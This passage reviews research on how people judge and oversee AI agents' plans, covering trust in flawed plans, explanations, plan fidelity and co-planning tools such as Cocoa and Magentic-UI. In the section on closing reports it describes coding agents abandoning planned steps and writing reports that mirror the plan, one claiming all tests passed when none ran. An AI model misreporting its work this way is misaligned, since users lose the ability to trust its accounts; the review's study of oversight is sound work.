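He and colleagues conclude that involving users does not calibrate their trust, and they suggest that plausible plans mislead people into trusting an agent that is wrong. The first claim holds for the plans they tested. People trusted flawed plans about as often as perfect ones, and neither editing plans nor approving actions measurably improved their judgement.

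All three flawed plans were for high-risk tasks and all three perfect plans were for low-risk tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk. This is less of a problem for the main finding, because a visible flaw and a high risk should both make people more cautious, yet trust was almost the same in the two sets of tasks. Participants' ability to spot flaws could have gone undetected only if something else about the high-risk tasks increased trust, such as plans that were longer and looked more thorough.

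The researchers' pairing of poor plans with risky tasks weakens their conclusions about risk even more. They found that people who perceived more risk trusted the plans less (r = −0.293), and that perceived risk was higher where plans were worse. They suggest that users may only notice the risk when a plan is relatively poor. But because the tasks with poor plans were also riskier, perceived risk would be higher for those plans even if nobody had noticed any flaws.

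A more serious limit is that the experiment used only three flawed plans. It had 248 participants, but adding more would not make those plans more typical. All three flaws were also hard to see without knowing how the agent's tools worked. In the TV repair task, for example, the faulty last step was to send the user the reservation number, as the user had asked. This was a flaw because no tool could send it, and when the agent reached this step, it requested the repair a second time.

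None of the three plans had an error that an ordinary user would be well placed to catch, such as the wrong day or a missing destination. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people can catch technical flaws in a plan, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would notice that the plan for the dentist appointment leaves out the message to Maria.

It is unclear how serious the flaw in task 2 was. According to the researchers' appendix, the agent can't complete the task correctly without looking up the full card number. But in their results, the agent, working alone from the plan without that step, matched the correct solution exactly 78% of the time. Others could investigate this using the researchers' published code and data, *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025).

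The plans' plausibility may have caused the misplaced trust, but this is still a hypothesis. It fits some of the comments, such as "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement", but the researchers did not vary how plausible the plans looked, for instance by giving some people a rougher version with the same flaw. People may also have said yes because they generally trusted the assistant, because they had forgotten the format rules, or because a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

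The researchers conclude that editing can improve performance when the plan is bad and reduce it when the plan is good. The evidence for each effect comes mainly from one task. The harm in the alarm task is more worrying, because people did worse than if they had left the plan alone. Editing helped slightly in the currency task, but the problem it addressed came from the agent's rigid rule of one action per step.

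The researchers also conclude that involvement in execution brings "more consistent benefits" than involvement in planning. The evidence for this is weaker. The benefit was significant only for the Japan trip, and the analysis of execution excludes every case in which a participant had made the plan worse. The researchers excluded these cases to compare execution on plans of similar quality, but worse plans are one effect of letting people edit, so the exclusion removes much of the harm and keeps the benefit.

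In the alarm task, dropping these cases raises the success rate of the edit-only group from 0.75 to 0.94, almost the same as in the automatic group. The average for the edit-and-approve group rises from 0.56 to 0.58. The Japan result hardly changes, so it does not depend on the dropped cases.

Dropping these cases also makes the two editing groups harder to compare. Both used the same editing screen, but in the alarm task the edit-only group's plans were rated 4.3 on average and the edit-and-approve group's 4.8, so more of the edit-only group's cases were probably dropped. The difference in ratings could be chance, or people in the edit-and-approve group may have learned what the agent needed by watching their earlier plans turn into actions one by one. Either way, that group often had a better plan before it approved any actions, so approval can't fully explain its better results.

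A newer model would probably make fewer of the kind of mistakes participants caught in the Japan task. It would also write more plans that are correct from the start, which people can only leave alone or make worse, so the success rates from this experiment are a poor guide to current agents. The finding that people trusted good and bad plans almost equally depends less on the model's age, because better models can still write plans with flaws that are hard to see.

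## Why people trust plans that are wrong

People in the plan-then-execute experiment trusted flawed plans about as often as perfect ones. This may be because they judged how well the plans read, which is a poor indicator of whether the steps would work.

A plan is plausible if it reads well and covers the request. It is correct if the steps, carried out in order, would reach the goal. Take an invented plan for a robot with two grippers, each of which can hold one ball. The robot starts in room 1 with balls 1 and 2, and ball 3 is in room 2. The goal is to have balls 1 and 2 in room 2 and ball 3 in room 1:

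1. Pick up ball 1 with the left gripper.
2. Pick up ball 2 with the right gripper.
3. Move to room 2.
4. Drop ball 1.
5. Pick up ball 3 with the right gripper.
6. Drop ball 2.
7. Move to room 1.
8. Drop ball 3.

The plan sends every ball to the correct room, but it fails at step 5 because the right gripper is still holding ball 2. Using the left gripper instead would fix it. Readers can see in one reading that the plan covers the request, but to find the error they have to track what each gripper is holding.

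Everyday plans can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent plans to cancel Tuesday's dentist appointment and then look for a free time on Thursday. Each step sounds sensible, but if Thursday is full, the user ends up with no appointment.

### Robot plans that people could check

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people judge plans for robot puzzles of this kind. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a classical planning program that was always right. The other three were versions of GPT-4o, each right half the time: one on its own, one with explanations, and one that could revise its plan. Participants earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

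Participants' trust rose with the correctness of the plans. After reading a plan, they rated their trust in the classical program at 5.68 out of 7 on average, and their trust in GPT-4o on its own at 3.97. After they learned whether the plan was right, the ratings were 6.27 and 3.85. Careful reading may explain only part of the gap in the earlier ratings, because by the second plan participants already knew how the same planner's first plan had turned out.

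Participants' decisions are better evidence that they could judge the plans. They accepted or rejected the plans GPT-4o made on its own before they learned the outcome, and they were right 1.52 times out of 2 on average (76%). If they had accepted every plan, they would have been right half the time.

Differences between the tasks may explain why people did so much better here than in the plan-then-execute experiment. The robot can only move, pick things up and drop them, and participants could see the starting position and the goal, so they had everything they needed to find an error. The flaws in the currency and TV repair plans were harder to see, and participants earned no bonus for judging those plans correctly.

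Participants in the study also judged plans more accurately when they had explanations. They were right an average of 1.76 times out of 2, compared with 1.52 without explanations (p = 0.020). But they read each explanation before deciding, and it included whether the plan was right. For example, they might read that the plan was wrong because the robot had not moved ball 4. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people find errors for themselves. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, whereas an LLM explaining its own plan could get the explanation wrong too.

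Some of the paper's statistics can't be right. The paper reports Z = −4.31 and p = 0.071 for the difference in accuracy between the classical program and GPT-4o, but that Z value corresponds to a p of about 0.00002. Several other tests have the same mismatch, so the averages are a safer guide than the significance tests. The difference in accuracy (1.76 against 1.52) is also hard to interpret, because someone who accepted every plan would score 2 with the classical program and 1 with GPT-4o.

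### Reasons in favour and none against

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people accept plausible errors. An explanation may give only one side of the case, the text may be fluent, checking takes effort, and being able to change a plan may give people a feeling of control. Most of the relevant experiments used answers to questions rather than plans.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested one-sided explanations on 125 high-school graduates. Each person judged an LLM's answers to eight problems from an Indian entrance exam for engineering students. Half the answers were wrong, and the problems were hard enough that most participants could not solve them. Five groups of 25 saw the same kind of answer with different supporting text:

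| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

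The last column is what the researchers call false trust:

`false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted`

The researchers conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. This fits the one-sided explanations best, because people who read them accepted more of both right and wrong answers. It doesn't fit the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. By the researchers' own measure, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, which they attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

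All these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements, and the researchers report no significance tests for these figures.

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations make people agree more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented LLM called Theta, half of them wrong, and then gave their own. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

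| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no sources, its explanations increased participants' agreement with its answers by 11 percentage points when it was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was already high because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. Many participants might have given the same wrong answers without Theta.

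### Fluent and confident wording

Good writing can make a weak answer attractive. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers in which one was objectively better. Many preferred the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. People also expect detail and clear next steps from a good plan.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Each person judged one example. The researchers planted errors in many of the examples and wrote the reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. The confident version used phrases such as "it is evident that".

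When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 50.4% of people said yes if its tone was hedged, 47.0% if it was neutral and 40.5% if it was confident. The difference between the neutral and confident versions was statistically significant, but people's stated trust was 2.70 out of 7 for both. Confident wording seems to have made people less likely to notice or report a problem, without making them trust the system more.

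Length seems to matter less. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict which job applicants an employer would hire. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI recommendation and decided again. In half the rounds, they also had a rating of the applicant's personality, which they knew the AI lacked.

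In those rounds, showing participants reasoning raised their agreement with the AI's recommendation, but showing them more of it made almost no difference. Their final decisions matched the recommendation 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The long version contained three lines of argument for the same recommendation, and the brief one contained only the first.

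Participants made slightly less use of the personality rating when they also had reasoning to read. Knowing the rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning, and 15.0 with long reasoning.

None of these experiments shows that fluent writing makes people trust a flawed plan. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same plan with a missing step, written fluently for one and awkwardly for the other.

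### The effort of checking

People may also accept errors because looking for them takes time. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, people said they often verified answers that mattered to them at work or in private life, but usually accepted answers about everyday or minor matters without checking. Many would probably consider moving a dentist appointment one of those matters.

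People may also check less as a task goes on. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants planned a task together with an LLM. They often checked intermediate results early on, but less in the second half of the session as they hurried to finish.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, even though it took only a click. When people did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even they usually got the question wrong when Theta did, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

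*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to earlier research in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer only weakly.

Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported an error in 69.0% of examples with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of examples that had none. A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but can only notice a missing step by working out what should have been there.

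People in this study were asked directly about errors, which most assistants don't do, so people may miss even more in ordinary use. The researchers also examined reasoning from six AI models on the same kind of task and found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of the examples.

People who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors. Those who reported the error averaged 1.99. This suggests that people lower their trust when they see a flaw, and that the main problem is that they miss it. But people who already distrust an AI model may also be quicker to report errors.

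If people miss flaws because they don't look for them, making them stop and think might help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps.

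Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who identified an assumption accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no question and only clicked "Proceed", so the study's conclusion that the assumption question reduced overreliance most effectively is too strong.

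The result is even less clear in a second analysis, which accounts for differences between people and tasks. Contrary to the raw results, it ranks the four groups in the opposite order for accuracy, with the assumption group last, and shows people judging flawed plans more accurately than sound ones. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally swapped right and wrong judgements in this analysis, but they don't mention a mistake and describe the order of the groups as consistent with the raw results.

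### The feeling of control

People might trust a plan more because they had a say in it. In one session of the robot experiment, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line on. Afterwards they rated their trust at 4.45, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o on its own, but judged fewer plans correctly (1.38 out of 2, compared with 1.52). Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that a revised plan must be better.

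The trust ratings are also hard to compare. People gave the 3.85 rating just after learning whether the plan was right, and half the time it was wrong. They gave the 4.45 rating after seeing a revised plan, without being told whether it was right. The second rating may be higher only because nobody had told them the revised plan was wrong.

In the plan-then-execute experiment, people who could edit plans had more control than those in the robot study, yet they didn't trust the plans more and were less confident in the planning. A feeling of control is therefore the least supported of these explanations. A better test would be to show two groups the same final plan and tell only one that the agent had revised it at their request.

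### Explanations that give the error away

Explanations can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer when they contradict it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, for example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation said that Brazil had about 213 million people out of about 430 million on the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

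This evidence is limited because only three of the 12 wrong answers had such a contradiction. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may also have been easier. Still, the evidence fits Park and colleagues' finding that people notice contradictions far more often than missing steps.

Showing people reasons for and against an answer may also help. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer. But they accepted more of the right answers (67.7% vs. 60.4%) and fewer of the wrong ones (46.9% vs. 54.2%). This is better than general suspicion, which would have lowered both figures. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap could be due to chance.

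People were not good at recognising which reasoning would help them. When participants found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers but judged only 55.8% of them correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% of them correctly. Reasoning that people could not follow may have usefully led them to doubt the answer.

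For a plan, a two-sided explanation could list what might go wrong, such as having no free appointments on Thursday. A checking program such as VAL could be more precise, reporting that step 5 of the robot plan fails because the right gripper is full. The explanations in the robot study included this kind of detail, but participants also learned the verdict, so the study could not show whether the detail alone would have helped.

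### From answers to plans

The experiments on explanations can't show whether people would be better off without a plan. Researchers can remove the explanation from an answer and still have something for people to judge, but a plan's steps are both the explanation and the thing the user has to approve.

Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to automated tasks. One reason for caution is that the exam problems and factual questions were deliberately hard to check, whereas people planning their own errands know what they want. Someone who wants to tell Maria in person doesn't need expertise to object to a plan to send her a message. The hiring experiment suggests that people use such private knowledge, though somewhat less when they see the AI's reasoning.

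Other errors in a plan may be harder to judge than a wrong answer, because the user has to predict what the agent will do with each step. Showing more of the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), seeing the steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much.

The finding about missing steps probably carries over best to plans, because noticing a missing step in either an argument or a plan requires people to think of something that isn't on the screen. But the 39.4% figure comes from moral judgements and shouldn't serve as an estimate for plans. Ghosh and colleagues planted a missing step in only one plan and did not design their experiment to compare types of error.

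Finally, half of the AI's answers in the exam and factual-question experiments were wrong, as were half of GPT-4o's robot plans. An assistant that people use every day would have to be right much more often, so users would have less reason to look for the mistakes that remain.

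## Whether agents carry out the plans they show

Even if a user finds every flaw in a plan, the agent may not follow it. How well the plan predicts what will happen depends on plan fidelity, which is how closely the agent's actions match the plan it showed.

High fidelity helps only when the plan is good. The dentist request can illustrate the four possible cases:

| | The agent follows the plan | The agent departs from the plan |
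|---|---|---|
| **Good plan:** find a free time on Thursday, move the appointment, message Maria | It moves the appointment and messages Maria | It moves the appointment but never messages Maria |
| **Bad plan:** cancel Tuesday's appointment, then look for a time on Thursday | It cancels, finds Thursday full and leaves the user with no appointment | It checks Thursday first, finds it full and keeps Tuesday's appointment |

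In two of these cases the agent succeeds, once because it followed the plan and once because it didn't. Researchers therefore can't tell from a success rate whether an agent follows its plans. They have to compare the plan with the log of actions.

### Agents that receive a plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets an LLM search, edit and test code. Four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) tried to fix real bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. This plan was part of the agent's built-in instructions, so the models hadn't written it and no user had approved it.

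The researchers scored each run from 0 to 1:

`compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)`

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Focus falls below 1 if the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. In one run, the agent found the code and changed it without writing or running any tests, and the change did not fix the bug. Its coverage and order were both 0.5 and its focus was 1, which gives a score of about 0.63. In another run, the agent went through all four phases in order and fixed its bug.

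All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, but closer compliance was associated with significantly more success only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so a low compliance score could simply mean that the bug was easy.

The researchers also tested worse plans, such as ones that left out the reproduction test or the final check, and concluded that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. However, part of the harm came from one model's formatting errors rather than from following bad advice. DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 cases when its plan lacked the reproduction phase.

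Even the standard plan was wrong for some bugs. In a few cases, a model following it wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the code without passing that test. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have seen solutions to some of these bugs in training.

### Agents that write their own plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested agents that write a plan before acting, which is closer to what users see. They ran three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four sets of tasks. One was ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household jobs such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The others were software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and two sets of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena.

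In the basic version, the agent kept its plan as text in its history and chose each action in an ordinary ReAct loop. Software then checked whether the agent had completed all the checkable steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents did this in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, depending on the model and the tasks, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

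These percentages are rough. Two people checked 100 ALFWorld runs by hand, and their agreement with each other was low (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their agreement with the software was about as low. If trained annotators can't agree on whether an agent followed its plan, ordinary users will probably struggle to tell too.

The researchers then built programs that enforce particular kinds of plan. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the ALFWorld tasks:

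| How the agent worked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No written plan | 0.44 |
| Plan kept as text, ordinary ReAct loop | 0.48 |
| Fixed plan, with no changes allowed | 0.56 |
| Plan revised after each step where necessary | 0.63 |
| Agent chose the kind of plan, matching program enforced it | 0.72 |
| Task divided into subgoals for separate workers | 0.84 |
| Several plans carried out, best run chosen | 0.92 |

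The study's main result is the rise from 0.48 to 0.92, but the best method carries out several complete plans and has an LLM judge pick one of the runs. An assistant could hardly do this with a real dental practice, because it would have to make several bookings. The extra attempts explain only some of the gain, since the method still did better than three ordinary ReAct runs with the same judge.

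The fixed plan is the most relevant comparison for a user who approves a plan in advance. Making the agent follow that plan raised success by only about eight percentage points. The larger gains came from programs that also changed how the agent planned and divided the work, so they can't be attributed only to following the plan more closely. Gains were also smaller on SWE-bench, where the best method raised the same model's success from 0.36 to 0.44.

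Better-looking plans didn't lead to much better results either. An LLM judge gave the plans in the ordinary loop an average of 2.84 out of 3, and the agent succeeded about half the time. The most successful method's plans scored only 2.53. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was at most 0.18.

### How actions come apart from the plan

Agents sometimes fail to carry out a plan because a step is vague. "Move the appointment to the earliest of those times" doesn't give a date, so the agent has to choose one from its history, which might include a list covering two Thursdays. If it picks the wrong Thursday, the tool accepts the call because the date is valid. The confirmation then shows the wrong date, but the agent may go straight on to the next step, messaging Maria. In the plan-then-execute experiment, wrong values accounted for about half of the failures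 after top-rated plans.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the earliest serious error in each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They attributed it to planning or deciding what to do in 24 runs, and to issuing or carrying out an action in 34. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. An LLM annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents make such errors.

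New information can also make a step obsolete, for example if Thursday turns out to be full. The agent can then stop, ask the user, or choose another day and carry on. Changing the plan is often sensible but doesn't always improve the result. On ALFWorld, all three models did better when they could revise the plan than when they had to keep to it. On SWE-bench, two of the three did worse when they could revise it. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, fixed 24% of the bugs with revisions and 30% with a fixed plan.

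Finally, a plan can lose influence as the run goes on. The agent writes it near the start, and every action adds reasoning, tool results and error messages to the history from which the model chooses its next action. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured this inside Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks. They replayed each run with and without the exchange in which the model wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal state just before each action:

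`contrast = 1 − cosine similarity of the two internal states`

A contrast of 0 means the two states point in the same direction, so the presence of the plan made no measurable difference. The contrast averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, about a quarter of the first value.

This doesn't mean the model had lost the plan, because the version without the plan still included the agent's later reasoning, which could repeat parts of it. The measure also concerns the model's internal state, not its behaviour. In a small test with another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time.

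Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, found that a plan can strongly steer an agent, at least early in a task. Their agents handled tasks such as customer-service requests and chose which of two pieces of information to look up first. Changing which one the plan put first shifted the agents' choices by 67 to 99 percentage points. In the retail tasks, one model chose record A 91% of the time when the plan put A first and almost never when it put B first. But the model also chose A 85% of the time with no plan. An agent that seems to follow its plan may therefore be doing what it would have done anyway.

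Repeating the plan during the run might keep it guiding the agent's actions, but the results are mixed. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. On 30 household tasks, Mehta and Datta saw no benefit from repeating it. They also tested having software delete old messages to save space. The success rate was 57% with the full history, 22% with only the instructions and the latest four messages, and 21% with the plan kept as well. These figures come without significance tests, but they suggest that an agent also needs a record of what it has already done.

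### Abandoned steps and closing reports

Users could check afterwards whether the agent kept to the plan, but the agent's own report may not help much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recognisable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps.

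This is a coarse estimate. The researchers sorted steps and actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another could count as having kept to its plan. On the other hand, in a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the "planned steps" their software extracted were not in the agent's text.

Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code later when the agent had departed from the plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many of the departures were probably harmless, although developers may have missed some harmful ones.

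The agents' closing reports mentioned only 9.4% of their actions. Some omission is inevitable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More seriously, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (ρ = 0.55). A user who reads the report to find out what changed may therefore get something close to the plan they approved. The comparison covers only the types of action and their order, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. But some individual claims had no support, such as one agent's report that all tests passed when the log showed no test run.

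### What the user has approved

Approving a plan does not mean approving the actions the agent then takes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approval is "not blanket permission for any method". But a user who lets the agent continue in auto mode may see few of its actions when the plan has become a less reliable guide to what the agent does.

A user would not want the agent to cancel Tuesday's appointment just because a bad plan included that step, so an agent shouldn't always follow its plan exactly. It matters more which departures the agent may make without asking. Checking the free times twice doesn't affect the user, but booking a Friday appointment or messaging someone else does. Users can't count on noticing the important departures themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways in which agents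 depart from what people expect, and the users considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice.

One possible but untested design fix, suggested by He and colleagues, is to show the predicted action beside each step. This would reveal a wrong value that the agent has already chosen, but not a date that depends on a search the agent hasn't run.

Another approach is to make changes to the plan visible, which users also ask for. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking which planned steps have a matching action and which actions were never in the plan. They based this proposal on logs and did not test it with users. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent asks about important ambiguities before it carries out a plan, and reviews significant adjustments before it reports back. This workflow depends on the agent recognising which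 ambiguities and adjustments matter.

A stricter approach is for the agent to ask for approval again after a change. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests letting the agent first explore within set limits, then having it ask the user separately about anything beyond them. Actions within the scope of an earlier decision would need no new approval. In the dentist example, the agent could choose any free time on Thursday afternoon but would have to ask before booking Friday. The paper proposes this for future research and reports no results from users.

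The nearest test with people is the plan-then-execute experiment, where having users approve every action clearly helped in only one of six tasks. Asking for approval only after a change would interrupt users less often and might make them read each request more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

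## Correcting the plan together with the agent

With approval, the user can only accept or reject the agent's plan. In co-planning, the user and agent write or revise the plan together. The user can add, delete, reorder or rewrite steps, take over some of them, and return to the plan after work has begun.

In the dentist example, the user might replace the message to Maria with a phone call and make the call themselves. If the agent then finds that Thursday's only free time is 17:30, the user can go back and add a step to look at Friday morning. The plan-then-execute experiment didn't let users go back and change the plan in this way, so it couldn't show whether people make better changes once they have seen some results.

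### Cocoa: a plan inside a document

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) builds co-planning into a document editor for researchers. The user highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The user picks one, and it appears in the document as a list of steps they can edit like any other text. A switch beside each step assigns it to the agent or the user.

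The user can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time. After a step that searches for papers, for example, they can delete irrelevant papers and add ones the agent missed before the next step uses the list. They can also rewrite a step and run it again. If a change makes later steps pointless, the agent replaces them.

Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields, 14 of them PhD students, tried Cocoa on open questions from their own projects. Each spent 25 minutes on one question with Cocoa and 25 minutes on another with an ordinary chat window beside the document. Cocoa and the chat window used the same GPT-4o agent with the same tools for searching and summarising papers.

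Feng and colleagues coded the recordings and matched activities in the two versions by their purpose:

| Share of the session | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, or prompting the agent for new work | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Correcting results and doing steps, or prompting the agent for corrections | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Reading output | 33.6% | 54.1% |

With Cocoa, people spent less time reading and more time changing what the agent had produced (p < 0.001 for both), but planning time did not differ significantly. Participants spent the remaining time waiting or talking to the researcher. The activities are not perfectly comparable across systems, because only Cocoa let users assign steps to themselves.

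Participants completed 86 steps. They edited the text of 28 (32.6%), reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4, so they left most of the agent's steps unchanged. They made some of the changes because of earlier results. One participant read the agent's summaries of papers, then added a step asking for ideas on what to do next. Another reran a search to cover their preferred conferences and journals.

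On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily people could steer the system was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with chat (p = 0.005), and nobody rated chat higher. The median rating for ease of use was 4 with Cocoa and 4.5 with chat, but the difference was not significant. Both systems had a median rating of 3.5 for how useful and insightful their output was.

Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa makes the agent easier to steer without making it harder to use. The first claim is well supported as a description of how participants felt. The second is less certain, because 16 people are too few to rule out a modest loss in ease of use, and they had watched a video about Cocoa and practised with it for about ten minutes. Participants rated usefulness themselves, so the study can't show whether their research was any better.

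Most participants in the lab gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some for lack of time. Seven participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and working out the main idea. One often kept the last step because it concerned the new part of the project and because, they said, "I don't trust the agent." All seven had volunteered to continue using the system, so they may not be typical.

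### Magentic-UI: planning, approval and takeover

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that browses the web, runs code and works with files. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows a plan that the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. It returns an updated plan after each change and starts work only when the user accepts one.

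While the agent is working, the user can pause it and take over its browser, for instance to enter payment details, then hand control back. The agent can also ask for help when it is stuck. If it decides the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

A separate check covers individual actions. The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system requires the user's approval to upload a file, which is always irreversible, but not to scroll down a page. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a second LLM decides whether the user needs to approve.

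### Simulated users who knew the solution

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the value of user help by simulating users with LLMs told to act as a person would. The agent, running on GPT-4o, attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks that may require searching the web, using code or reading files. The simulated user gave feedback on plans, helped when the agent asked, and answered the question itself if the agent gave no answer.

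| Simulated user | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| A stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% |
| The same model as the agent, with notes on the solution | 51.9% |

The notes about the task contained a person's plan for solving it, and this plan often included the answer. This may be why knowledge about the task appeared to help more than a better model. The researchers adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it giving the answer away, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks in which the agent gave a final answer.

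A bigger problem is that the simulated user with notes supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, or about 29. The gain over the agent alone was about 35 tasks. If most of those 29 answers were right, they could account for much of the gain, leaving little of it to better planning.

Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. But people can also skim a plan, make it worse or be unable to help, and they seldom have a written solution beside them. The simulation shows that the system can use help from a well-informed helper, but it doesn't measure how often real users could provide that help.

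### Twelve real users

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The study had no comparison group and did not measure success, so it describes only how people used the system and what they thought of it.

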